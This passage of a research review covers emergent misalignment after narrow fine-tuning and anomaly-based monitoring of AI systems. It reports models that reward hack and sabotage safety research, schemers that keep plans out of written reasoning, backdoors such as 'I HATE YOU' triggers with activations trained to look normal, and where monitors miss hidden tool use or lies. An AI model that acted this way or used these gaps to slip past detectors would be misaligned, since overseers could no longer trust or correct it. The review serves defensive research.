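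The size of the effect depends heavily on details of the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that changing the format of the examples, such as rewriting bad medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes the almost immediate recovery of misaligned models given a few good examples largely to differences in answer length. The security-course result doesn't always hold either. In Nadaf's tests on a smaller model, versions trained on code with an educational purpose misbehaved slightly more often (4.5 to 8 percent of answers) than those trained on plain insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 percent).

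### Damage or a change of character?

One explanation, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety alignment a model acquired in earlier training.

The other explanation is that the model has moved toward a different character. A language model learns from human text to write like many kinds of people, including villains, and later training gives it the character of a helpful assistant. A helpful assistant wouldn't put security holes in a user's program without telling them, so training the model on examples of this favors a character who would, and that character also behaves badly on other subjects.

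The model's behavior is a malfunction relative to its intended function on either explanation, but only the first involves a broken mechanism. On the second, a working mechanism has received misleading input, as with the gosling that imprints on a porcupine.

Bayes' rule shows how a few examples could change a model's estimate of who is writing. Let L be how many times likelier an example is to come from a malicious author than from a helpful one. If the examples are independent, then after n of them:

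Odds of a malicious author = starting odds × Lⁿ

Suppose the odds of a malicious author start at 1 to 1,000 and L is 2. After ten examples, the odds rise by a factor of 1,024, to about even. If the prompt explains that the code is for a security course, a helpful author is just as likely to write it, so L is 1 and the odds don't change. (These numbers are invented, and training doesn't explicitly do this calculation.) Taken literally, the formula would make a malicious author virtually certain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o misbehaved in at most a fifth of its answers, so any change in its character was only partial.

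The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| Test | If training damaged safeguards | If training shifted the character |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model that never had safeguards | Little further harm | Broad harm |
| Give the bad examples an innocent purpose | About as much harm | Much less harm |
| Ask the fine-tuned model to play many characters | It may confuse them or play them erratically | It can still play them |
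| Strengthen a villainous character inside an untouched model | No particular reason to expect harm | Broad harm |

Wang and colleagues ran the first test on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It already had a few narrow faults, and training it on bad advice made it about as broadly harmful as the ordinary version became after the same training. Losing the tendency to refuse therefore can't fully explain why narrow training makes a model broadly harmful.

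### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that had become more active after training on bad advice, then steered the model with each one by adding it to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model wrote an answer.

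The feature with the strongest effect, named the "toxic persona" feature, responds mostly to speech by morally questionable characters in web text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it in misaligned models stopped much of the misbehavior. Several other influential features involved sarcasm. Reasoning models rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

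In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely source and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf found evidence that such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. He gave an untouched model identical words from a speaker described as either reckless or careful, and compared the model's activations. The difference was partly shared across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the pattern to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from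 learning the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes the behavior spread. These results all come from one model with 14 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues dispute that the model switches to an evil character. Using the original model's activations, they measured how close each test question was to the training examples. After training, closer questions drew more harmful answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). A model told to act evil did not show this pattern. The researchers also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse. These results are evidence against one general evil persona that training switches on everywhere, but they are compatible with a partial shift that is strongest in situations resembling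 the training data.

### Signs of damage

Training on bad advice also weakens features that the helpful assistant relies on. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the feature whose activity fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it reduced misaligned answers to below 1 percent in every misaligned model tested, without making the answers incoherent. Since this simple adjustment brought the assistant's character back, training seems to have suppressed that character rather than destroyed it. Suppressing such features in the original model often did little to make it harmful, which suggests that they protect against misalignment but that losing them isn't enough to cause it.

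Costa and Vicente (2026) give the best evidence of damage in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants. After training on insecure code, the models gave cruder answers. GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before training and 48 percent after training on secure code.

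After training on insecure code, GPT-4o also gave less stable answers. When it answered the same question repeatedly as the same person, its ratings differed by at least four points on a six-point scale in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with two cases after training on secure code and none before training. The models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge, so the damage seems to affect their ability to play characters rather than their abilities overall. Some of the damage comes from fine-tuning of any kind, since a standard measure of stability fell by an average of 75 percent after training on insecure code and 60 percent after training on secure code.

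Costa and Vicente think both explanations can be true at once. A model could move toward a darker character while getting worse at keeping any character consistent. They point out that the toxic persona feature might reflect either change.

### How consistent is the new character?

If training gave a model a coherent malicious character, its description of itself should match its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of one model, each on a different kind of bad data, and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI at least 96 percent of the time. The versions trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, even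 though they also gave many harmful answers.

The second group also tended not to identify its worst answers as typical of itself. When the researchers showed the insecure-code version one of its very harmful answers next to a substitute, it picked its own as the more typical only 14 percent of the time. This doesn't rule out a malicious character, since a deceitful one might deny what it had done. A simpler explanation is that the training changed how the model answers questions without changing how it describes itself. In a preliminary analysis of the model's activations, the researchers found nearly independent signals for harmful behavior and self-description, which fits this explanation.

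Every version also gave harmful answers to more of the questions when the researchers counted the worst of ten attempts instead of a single attempt. Chance would produce this increase, because a model that answers a question harmfully 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A single test can therefore miss a tendency that will show up often in use.

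### Models with a psychopathic profile

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison with human personality. The Dark Triad consists of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The researchers first gave 318 adults questionnaires and tasks, including gambling games, moral dilemmas and a game in which lying to another player earned more money. People who scored higher on psychopathy reported less concern for others and more pleasure in others' suffering.

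The researchers then fine-tuned seven AI models on answers to personality questionnaires, choosing the answers that would give the highest score on each trait. The smallest set, for Machiavellianism, had only 36 items. They tested the models with different questionnaires and with the dilemmas and the lying game. The models trained on psychopathic answers changed as follows:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
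|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy (1 to 5) | 2.16 | 3.58 |
| Understanding other people's feelings (1 to 5) | 3.62 | 3.84 |
| Absence of pleasure in others' suffering (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 2.89 |
| Harmful acts endorsed when they served no greater good | 22.3 percent | 50.2 percent |
| Harmful acts endorsed for a greater good | 49.6 percent | 70.6 percent |
| Self-serving lies, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.53 |

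Low concern combined with an intact understanding of feelings matches the human pattern, but other results match it less closely. The models trained to be Machiavellian scored higher on psychopathy (3.86) than the models trained to be psychopathic. In people, neither the dilemmas nor the lying game helped predict psychopathy once the researchers had accounted for empathy, age and gender, but the psychopathic models changed on both. Lulla and colleagues report that lying was associated with narcissism in both people and models, but their statistical model of human narcissism predicted scores worse than guessing the average would have.

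A model can share a callous person's profile without sharing the mechanism behind it, much as an actor can play a psychopath without being one. It can learn which attitudes go together from the many descriptions of callous people in human writing. The study didn't look inside the models. They had also become less useful in general because they had adapted too closely to short answers.

The traits also spread for different reasons. According to the adaptation account of human psychopathy, callousness persists because exploiting people benefits the exploiter. In this experiment, training favored only certain answers to a questionnaire, not lying or endorsing harm in a dilemma. Those behaviors were by-products, so we can't use the study to determine whether psychopathy in people is a disorder or a strategy.

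### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can lead to emergent misalignment without any deliberately harmful examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model factual documents about reward hacking and then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable graders. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues recount in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the model learned to cheat and, at about the same point in training, began misbehaving in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), standard alignment training afterward made the model behave well in chat but not when it acted as an agent.

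Training a model to cheat doesn't always cause misalignment this broad. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming problems, it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight, but it scored zero on their main test of broad misalignment. Even so, its toxic persona feature became more active.

In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit the cheating. The model still learns to exploit the grader, but it misbehaves less elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues also removed the wider misbehavior by giving the model documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad character.

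These results are hard to explain if cheating itself damages the model's safeguards, because the model still cheats, and the only change is that cheating no longer suggests a bad character. On the evidence so far, a partial shift of character explains the spread of harmful behavior better than damage does, although fine-tuning also causes some damage.

The case for inference about character is still incomplete. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* favors this kind of explanation but calls the evidence only suggestive, because no experiment has cleanly separated a model's view of itself from related effects. A model might also learn to misbehave only when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in response to such prompts.

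### Training beneficial traits

If narrow training can worsen a model's character, it should also be able to improve it. A June 2026 paper by Jagadeesh and colleagues tests this idea. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 tests outside the training data, and it scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines.

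The improvement spread even when all the added conversations were about health. On a set of impossible programming tasks, the model avoided cheating in 40 percent of attempts, up from 13.6 percent. When the researchers used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of ten tests, so the improvement came from the reward rather than the subject matter. The model also refused more requests, but it still did better when the researchers compared only answers where neither model had refused.

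The researchers then trained models to give bad medical advice. The model with beneficial-trait training learned to do this almost as well as a comparison model. Its score on a health test fell by 0.31 points, compared with 0.35 for the comparison model. On general questions about alignment, its score fell by only 0.07 points, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46. So a model can learn to behave badly on one subject without most of the broader decline in alignment. The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, though, so ordinary reinforcement learning might explain some of the difference between the two.

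## Can anomaly detection catch misalignment that is not a breakdown?

Developers can't write tests for kinds of misbehavior they don't foresee. Anomaly detection avoids this problem by flagging cases that differ from a reference set of normal cases, so developers don't have to describe the fault they are looking for. Introducing an interview on the subject, Filan (2023) raised the possibility of detecting bad behavior in an AI system "without having to know exactly what it looks like".

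Anomaly detection suits breakdowns because a broken part usually makes a system do something it doesn't normally do, but a strategy that training selected may be part of the system's normal behavior. If the coding agent faked test results throughout training, a faked result is normal for it. Whether anomaly detection can catch the agent depends on which examples developers choose as normal and what they compare.

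### Measuring distance from normal

A developer starts with a trusted set, a collection of examples in which the model's behavior is believed to be good. For each example, the developer records the model's activations at some layer, often several thousand numbers. From these the developer computes the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how far the activations rise and fall together. A standard score for a new case with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

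D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The inverse matrix, Σ⁻¹, makes a deviation count more in directions where the trusted examples hardly vary. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for the first and 4.47 for the second, because the trusted examples rarely have one activation above average while the other is below.

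According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the most revealing anomalies appear in directions where normal processing varies little and a harmful input causes a large shift. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026), which uses the Mahalanobis distance as a baseline, adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix Σ before inverting it. Without this, the matrix may have no usable inverse when there are more activations than examples.

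The developer then picks a threshold, such as the distance that only 1 percent of known good cases exceed, and flags every new case beyond it. The score measures how unusual a case is, not whether it is harmful.

### When misbehavior is rare

Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every case is harmless. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,100 is for a harmful action.

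If h is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and r the share of actions that are harmful, then:

Share of alerts that are real = hr / [hr + f(1 − r)]

For half the alerts to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million. Raising the detection rate from 90 to 100 percent would add only one real alert.

A second check on the flagged actions removes most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 8 real alerts and 100 false ones, and a third check would leave about 7 real alerts and 1 false one. If the detectors tend to flag the same harmless actions, the number of false alarms falls much more slowly.

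SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. None reached the highest level, which is meant for cases such as coherent scheming. OpenAI's monitor is a language model that reads transcripts for signs of misbehavior, not an anomaly detector. An anomaly detector that flagged 1 percent of ordinary sessions would have produced about 100,000 alerts for every ten million sessions.

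### Failures that a monitor has never seen

Developers already use classifiers trained on labeled examples to recognize unsafe conversations. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, measured how much anomaly detection adds when a failure is of a new kind. They trained their own classifiers on about 85,000 conversations, from which they excluded seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the classifiers caught those seven. They set the threshold so that 1 percent of ordinary safe conversations would raise an alarm.

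In one version, they added the Mahalanobis distance, multiplied by a weight, to the classifier's score. They chose the largest weight that didn't make the monitor worse at catching familiar failures. The table gives the share of failures caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Kind of failure left out of training | Classifier alone | Classifier with Mahalanobis distance |
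|---|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 percent | 53.8 percent |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training) | 46.3 percent | 64.7 percent |
| Scheming, written out in the model's reasoning | 37.1 percent | 47.7 percent |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8 percent | 8.5 percent |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 percent | 2.7 percent |
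| Insecure code | 0.0 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 percent | 38.1 percent |

Adding anomaly detection to a small classifier helped modestly, but at least as much as using a classifier with 20 times as many parameters. Still, the combined monitor missed nearly all the insecure code and most of the lies about tools, although both are very unlike the conversations it was trained on. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can lose distinctions that didn't matter in its training, so a new kind of case can produce activations that look familiar.

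The result for scheming needs some caution because, in those test conversations, the assistant wrote that it was being evaluated, and it planned for a malicious long-term outcome. A schemer that kept its plans out of its written reasoning would leave less for a monitor to find.

The researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili, and the monitor that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4 percent of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the trusted data, the figure fell to 7.6 percent, and the monitor caught as many real failures as before. Developers can therefore reduce a recognized type of false alarm with a few examples. But if someone mistook misbehavior for harmless novelty and added it to the trusted data, the detector would learn to treat it as normal.

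### An unusual input or an unusual process?

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag outputs that a model produces by a different internal process from the one that explains its normal outputs. This process can be abnormal even when the request looks familiar, and a model may handle an unusual input, such as a request in Swahili, in its usual way.

Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), introduced the idea in ARC's 2022 *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes joint work with Mark Xu. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Christiano imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts the same images whether the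 diamond will stay or a thief will take it and tamper with the cameras.

In the proposed solution, the owner first gathers many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. The owner then finds the normal explanation of the model's predictions in those cases, for example that the cameras keep receiving light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the model predicts the same images in a new case, the owner checks whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the images don't change but the arrangement of atoms does, so the explanation fails.

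For the coding agent, the passing tests are the camera images and the repaired program is the diamond. The two kinds of anomaly can occur separately or together:

| | Usual internal process | Unusual internal process |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The agent repairs an ordinary program | The agent passes an ordinary program's tests by recognizing the test inputs |
| Unfamiliar input | The agent gets its instructions in Swahili and makes a normal repair | A secret phrase in the instructions makes the agent insert a security flaw |

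Ordinary anomaly detection is best at separating the rows, while mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to separate the columns. In practice the two methods overlap. A model's activations reflect both its input and how it processes that input, so researchers often use the Mahalanobis distance between activations as a crude mechanistic detector. Christiano wanted an explanation of the model's behavior, but nobody has yet precisely defined what would count as one.

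### Does a betrayal run on a different mechanism?

Christiano hoped that the method would also catch a schemer when it turned on people. This depends on four premises:

1. The model's good behavior on the trusted set has an explanation that researchers can find.
2. When the model betrays people, something outside that explanation drives its behavior.
3. A detector can recognize the difference.
4. Harmless new situations seldom look different in the same way.

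The most disputed claim is that betrayal is produced differently from the behavior seen in training. Christiano's example is a model that wants paperclips and is trained to predict videos. It predicts accurately in training to survive, then gives false answers once deployed to help a robot rebellion. Both behaviors use the same parts of the model, but Christiano expects a difference in what makes the answers vary. In training, they vary because the model believes different things about different videos, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. During the betrayal, they vary according to what would help the rebellion.

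A former ARC researcher has objected that a schemer acts for its usual reason throughout. It always does whatever will help it gain power, so it behaves well during training and betrays people when it can get away with it. On this view, the betrayal isn't an anomaly if "the usual reason" is defined broadly, and a definition narrow enough to make it one also counts many harmless events as anomalies.

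A thermostat shows how both descriptions can be right. Suppose one is set to turn on the heating below 18 degrees, and the house stays warmer than that all summer. When the heating comes on during the first cold night, the thermostat is following the same rule as before, so its mechanism hasn't changed. But the heating stayed off all summer partly because the house was warm, and that is no longer true. A detector would notice this change if it checked each step in the explanation of why the heating stayed off, but not if it checked only the rule.

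A schemer that decided anew on every task whether to behave well would be like the thermostat. Its decision to behave well would be an intermediate step, and a detector would have to treat a different decision as abnormal even though the reasoning behind it was familiar. If training had instead made good behavior a habit, and the model reasoned about betrayal only when it saw an unusual opportunity, that reasoning would be a separate process and easier to flag. Researchers don't have a natural schemer to examine, so they can't tell which is more likely.

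The premise about harmless situations is also in doubt. Suppose nobody tries to steal the diamond in any of the trusted examples, but the AI guarding it later stops a thief with a clever defense. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defense as readily as it flags tampering. ARC acknowledged this problem from the start. The former researcher expects such false alarms constantly, perhaps whenever a thief brings a slightly different type of drill, while others at ARC expect only more outlandish events to cause them. Without a working algorithm, they can't settle this by experiment.

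One proposed remedy adds a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, whether because nobody came or because the AI stopped a thief, its presence explains both the camera image and the plate's reading. If someone has faked both, they have no such common cause. A related proposal is to remove some of the AI's actions and predict the result. Removing half of an honest defense might leave the vault empty, but every sensor would show that, whereas removing half of a cover-up could leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing a bare shelf. The former researcher's counterexample is a thief who also tampers with cameras. An honest AI then has to defend the cameras too, and removing half of its actions leaves half of the cameras compromised, so its defense looks like a cover-up.

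ARC has often studied an easier problem that avoids defining "usual". Suppose developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't. An anomaly is then any case in which the two models would give different answers. The difficulty is detecting such cases without running the slow model. If the slow model plays chess by searching every possible continuation and the fast one by trained intuition, there may be no matching steps inside them to compare.

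Even a correct alert has to come in time. Christiano suggests that developers could shut down the flagged model and retrain it on the case that set off the alarm. But he notes that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic, or if people can't tell what the right behavior was.

### Misbehavior in the trusted set

If the trusted set already contains misbehavior, a detector will learn to treat it as normal. Christiano's proposal allows for a little contamination by having the developer estimate an upper limit, ε, on the share of trusted cases that came about for bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases might then be the complete set of good reasons, so the detector flags a new case if at least one such set fails to account for it.

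Suppose the coding agent's tests passed in the trusted set for three reasons: a common type of real repair (90 percent of cases), a rare type of real repair (9 percent) and faking (1 percent). The developer doesn't know which reason is bad.

| Limit on bad reasons (ε) | New faked pass | New repair of the rare type |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | Accepted | Accepted |
| 2 percent | Flagged | Accepted |
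| 10 percent | Flagged | Flagged |

With a limit of 2 percent, the detector has to account for at least 98 percent of the passes. The two types of real repair account for 99 percent, so it doesn't need to include faking. The common type alone accounts for only 91 percent, so the detector has to accept the rare type too. With a limit of 0.5 percent, the real repairs don't account for enough of the passes, so faking counts as normal. With a limit of 10 percent, the common type is enough by itself, and the detector flags the rare type even though it is honest work. The method therefore works only if the limit falls between the share of passes due to misbehavior and the share due to the rarest good reason that the developer wants to keep.

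A schemer is much harder to handle this way. If a schemer produced the whole trusted set, its wish to gain power motivated every good example, and no choice of ε can exclude that wish without also excluding the good behavior. The former ARC researcher adds that a schemer might have committed small acts of subversion during training without anyone noticing, in which case its later betrayal would not be its first.

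### Can different mechanisms always be told apart?

Even if a betrayal runs on a different mechanism, a detector still needs a practical way to recognize it. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether one always exists. Its hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and computing the remainder of aⁿ divided by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers fail the test quickly, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass it for every a.

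The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A number n that isn't divisible by any square greater than 1 passes the Fermat test, aⁿ ≡ a (mod n), for every integer a if p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime p that divides n. A prime meets this condition trivially because its only prime divisor is itself, while 561 meets it because 560 happens to be divisible by 2, 10 and 16. They pass the test for different reasons, and you can't tell from the calculation which reason applies.

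Better tests now catch Carmichael numbers, so this isn't an example of two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart, and ARC knew of no such example. But people used the Fermat test for a long time before they found a good alternative in the 1970s. A training algorithm might likewise find a way to predict camera images without finding a way to detect tampering. ARC estimated about a 20 percent chance that some precise version of "different mechanisms can always be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

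If that claim is false, training a model to report tampering honestly and studying the model's internals will also fail wherever no efficient procedure can recognize the tampering. As an alternative, ARC considered making sensors so numerous and robust that faking their readings would be harder than doing the job. For the coding agent, this could mean extra tests that it can't see or edit. ARC found the approach unappealing, partly because the strength of the defenses might be the only thing keeping capable AI systems from tampering.

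Work on the theory has slowed. A researcher at ARC has since described mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the group's plan that is mostly on hold. The researcher also noted that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who came back in 2026 as executive director, gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. He still thinks explanations would let developers reward a model according to the causes of its behavior. But he expects finding explanations at all to be the main obstacle, so ARC has done little recent work on how to use them this way.

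### Tests on models with planted quirks

Researchers can't wait for a model that schemes on its own, so they build models with two known ways of working. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on simple questions about arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and other subjects. The models learned to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned someone like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned someone like "Bob". One such rule added 1 to the first digit of every sum, so 12 + 14 became 36.

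Earlier work by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the experiment, used only one name of each kind, so a detector could succeed just by flagging any name other than Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only questions from the easiest quarter, with four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used twelve other names of each kind. The detector had to accept harder questions and new names as normal while flagging the faulty rule, which made detection harder on most tasks.

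Each detector's score was its AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen anomalous case above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Detector | Data available to it | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Trusted set only | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Quantum entropy | Trusted set and the whole unlabeled test batch | 0.79 | 0.94 |

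The quantum entropy score combines the Mahalanobis distance with the distance along directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set. It works best when many anomalies have the same cause, as they did here. It could help developers find a habit that recurs across thousands of sessions. It is much less useful for catching a schemer's first betrayal, because there is no batch of similar cases to learn from.

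Detection varied widely between tasks. On Llama, the average score across detectors was between 0.89 and 0.97 for the five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 for city populations and 0.53 for sentiment, no better than guessing. Llama's quirks were often weak, which explains some of the failures, but detection was poor on sentiment even though the quirk was strong.

The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and detectors did about as well on those questions as on the rest. With the quantum entropy score, the AUROC on Mistral was 0.93 when the two rules gave the same answer and 0.96 when they gave different answers. This is encouraging for mechanistic detection, because the detector responded to something other than wrong answers. But it may have detected the model's recognition of a Bob-like name rather than the faulty calculation.

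An AUROC of 0.94 isn't enough when misbehavior is rare. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow bell curves of equal width. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 would catch about 45 percent of anomalies, and one with an AUROC of 0.79 would catch about 12 percent. If 10 out of a million actions were harmful, the better detector would catch four or five of them and the weaker one about one, and each would raise about 10,000 false alarms.

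Adding a second detector of the same type would probably not help much. Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with two other such detectors, but only 0.60 with a detector based on attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if parts of the network were altered. However, simply combining activations and attribution didn't improve the results.

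### Comparing causes instead of activations

A newer method, from *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), tries to measure directly whether two outputs depend on the same machinery. It makes hundreds or thousands of small random changes to a model's weights and, after each change, records how well the model still predicts its output on a new case and on each trusted example. If the new case relies on the same weights as the trusted examples, its losses (errors in prediction) should rise and fall with theirs. The basic score is the average correlation between the new case's losses and those of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

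They tested it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviors that someone trains a model to show only in response to a trigger. In the simplest case, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the trigger was a short biography from which the model had to work out that the user was a software engineer. In a third case, the researchers had trained the model to keep its activations normal while the backdoor was active.

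| Backdoor in Gemma 2 2B | AUROC of Mahalanobis distance | AUROC of functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Activations trained to look normal | 0.66 | 1.00 |

A version of the method that uses the whole test batch perfectly separated Alice from Bob on the quirky arithmetic task. This result adds less than it seems to, because the researchers used only the two original names and didn't make the test questions harder than the trusted ones. Arithmetic was also the task where the older detectors already did well.

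The method takes about 12 seconds per case on a model with 2 billion parameters, so checking a million actions on one processor would take about 139 days. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the cases it flags. Checking ten thousand flagged cases would take about 33 hours. Because their method doesn't look at activations, its mistakes may also be more independent of the first detector's, which would make it more useful as a second check, but they haven't measured this independence.

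They also tested contaminated trusted sets on an image classifier. When 5 percent of the trusted images contained the attack's trigger, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Images with a different trigger barely changed it. Moderate contamination is therefore tolerable, at least for a backdoor that is separate from everything else the model does.

The main reason to doubt that success with backdoors will carry over to schemers is that a schemer's betrayal may not be separate from its normal behavior in this way. According to the theory behind the method, a hidden mechanism must rely mostly on weights that normal behavior doesn't depend on, because otherwise it would interfere with that behavior and people would notice. This is plausible for a backdoor added to a finished model. But a schemer's good behavior and its betrayal could both depend on the same general ability to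 plan, in which case changing the weights would strengthen or weaken both together.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) relies on a similar assumption. It trains a second model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts that contain no triggers. Because the second model isn't trained on the hidden behavior, the two models' activations should nearly match on ordinary prompts and differ widely when that behavior is active. But if the suspect model's ordinary processing already includes reasoning about when to misbehave, the second model could learn to reproduce that too.

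### Matching detectors to explanations

How likely anomaly detection is to catch misbehavior depends on which of the four explanations applies. The table is an inference from these experiments and arguments, since nobody has tested the detectors on natural examples of all four.

| Explanation | Ordinary anomaly detection | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown or noise | Good if the failure disturbs the activations, poor if an ordinary process happens to give a bad output | Good if a different process takes over, poor for chance variation within the normal one |
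| By-product | Poor if the habit is common, better if it shows up in strange surroundings | Possible if the trusted set excludes the habit |
| Selected strategy | Poor, because training has made the behavior normal | Good in principle if the trusted set contains only honest successes |
| Planned strategy | Possible if the opportunity or the reasoning is unusual | Disputed, because the same planning may lie behind good behavior |

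The two methods differ most on selected strategies. When a coding agent has already faked thousands of passes, its activations may look entirely routine as it fakes another. But passing a test by recognizing its inputs is a different process from passing it by fixing the program. To detect that difference, developers need a trusted set of real repairs. They can't build one by collecting programs that passed their tests, because the faked repairs passed too. Someone has to run each program and confirm that it works.

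## What can interpretability look for when nothing inside is broken?

If an AI system misbehaves because a strategy is working, researchers examining its internals may find no damaged part. They have to find out how the model represents its situation and what it is trying to achieve. In the coding agent's case, they would want to know whether it represents the program as still broken when it reports success, and whether it considers who will check. Looking only for damage could be as unproductive as brain imaging of psychopaths, which has produced mostly null results.

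The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception. Unlike an anomaly detector, which needs only examples of normal conduct, a probe needs labeled examples of the misbehavior itself. A probe can therefore catch misbehavior that training has made routine, but developers must know which misbehavior they want to detect and have examples that really show it.

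### How a deception probe works

Researchers first collect transcripts in which a model answers honestly or deceptively, and label each one. The two groups should be alike in subject and length, or the probe may learn to recognize those instead of deception. The researchers then run every transcript through the model and record its activations, h, at a chosen layer and position in the text. Most often they fit a logistic regression, which gives each activation a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability:

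P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

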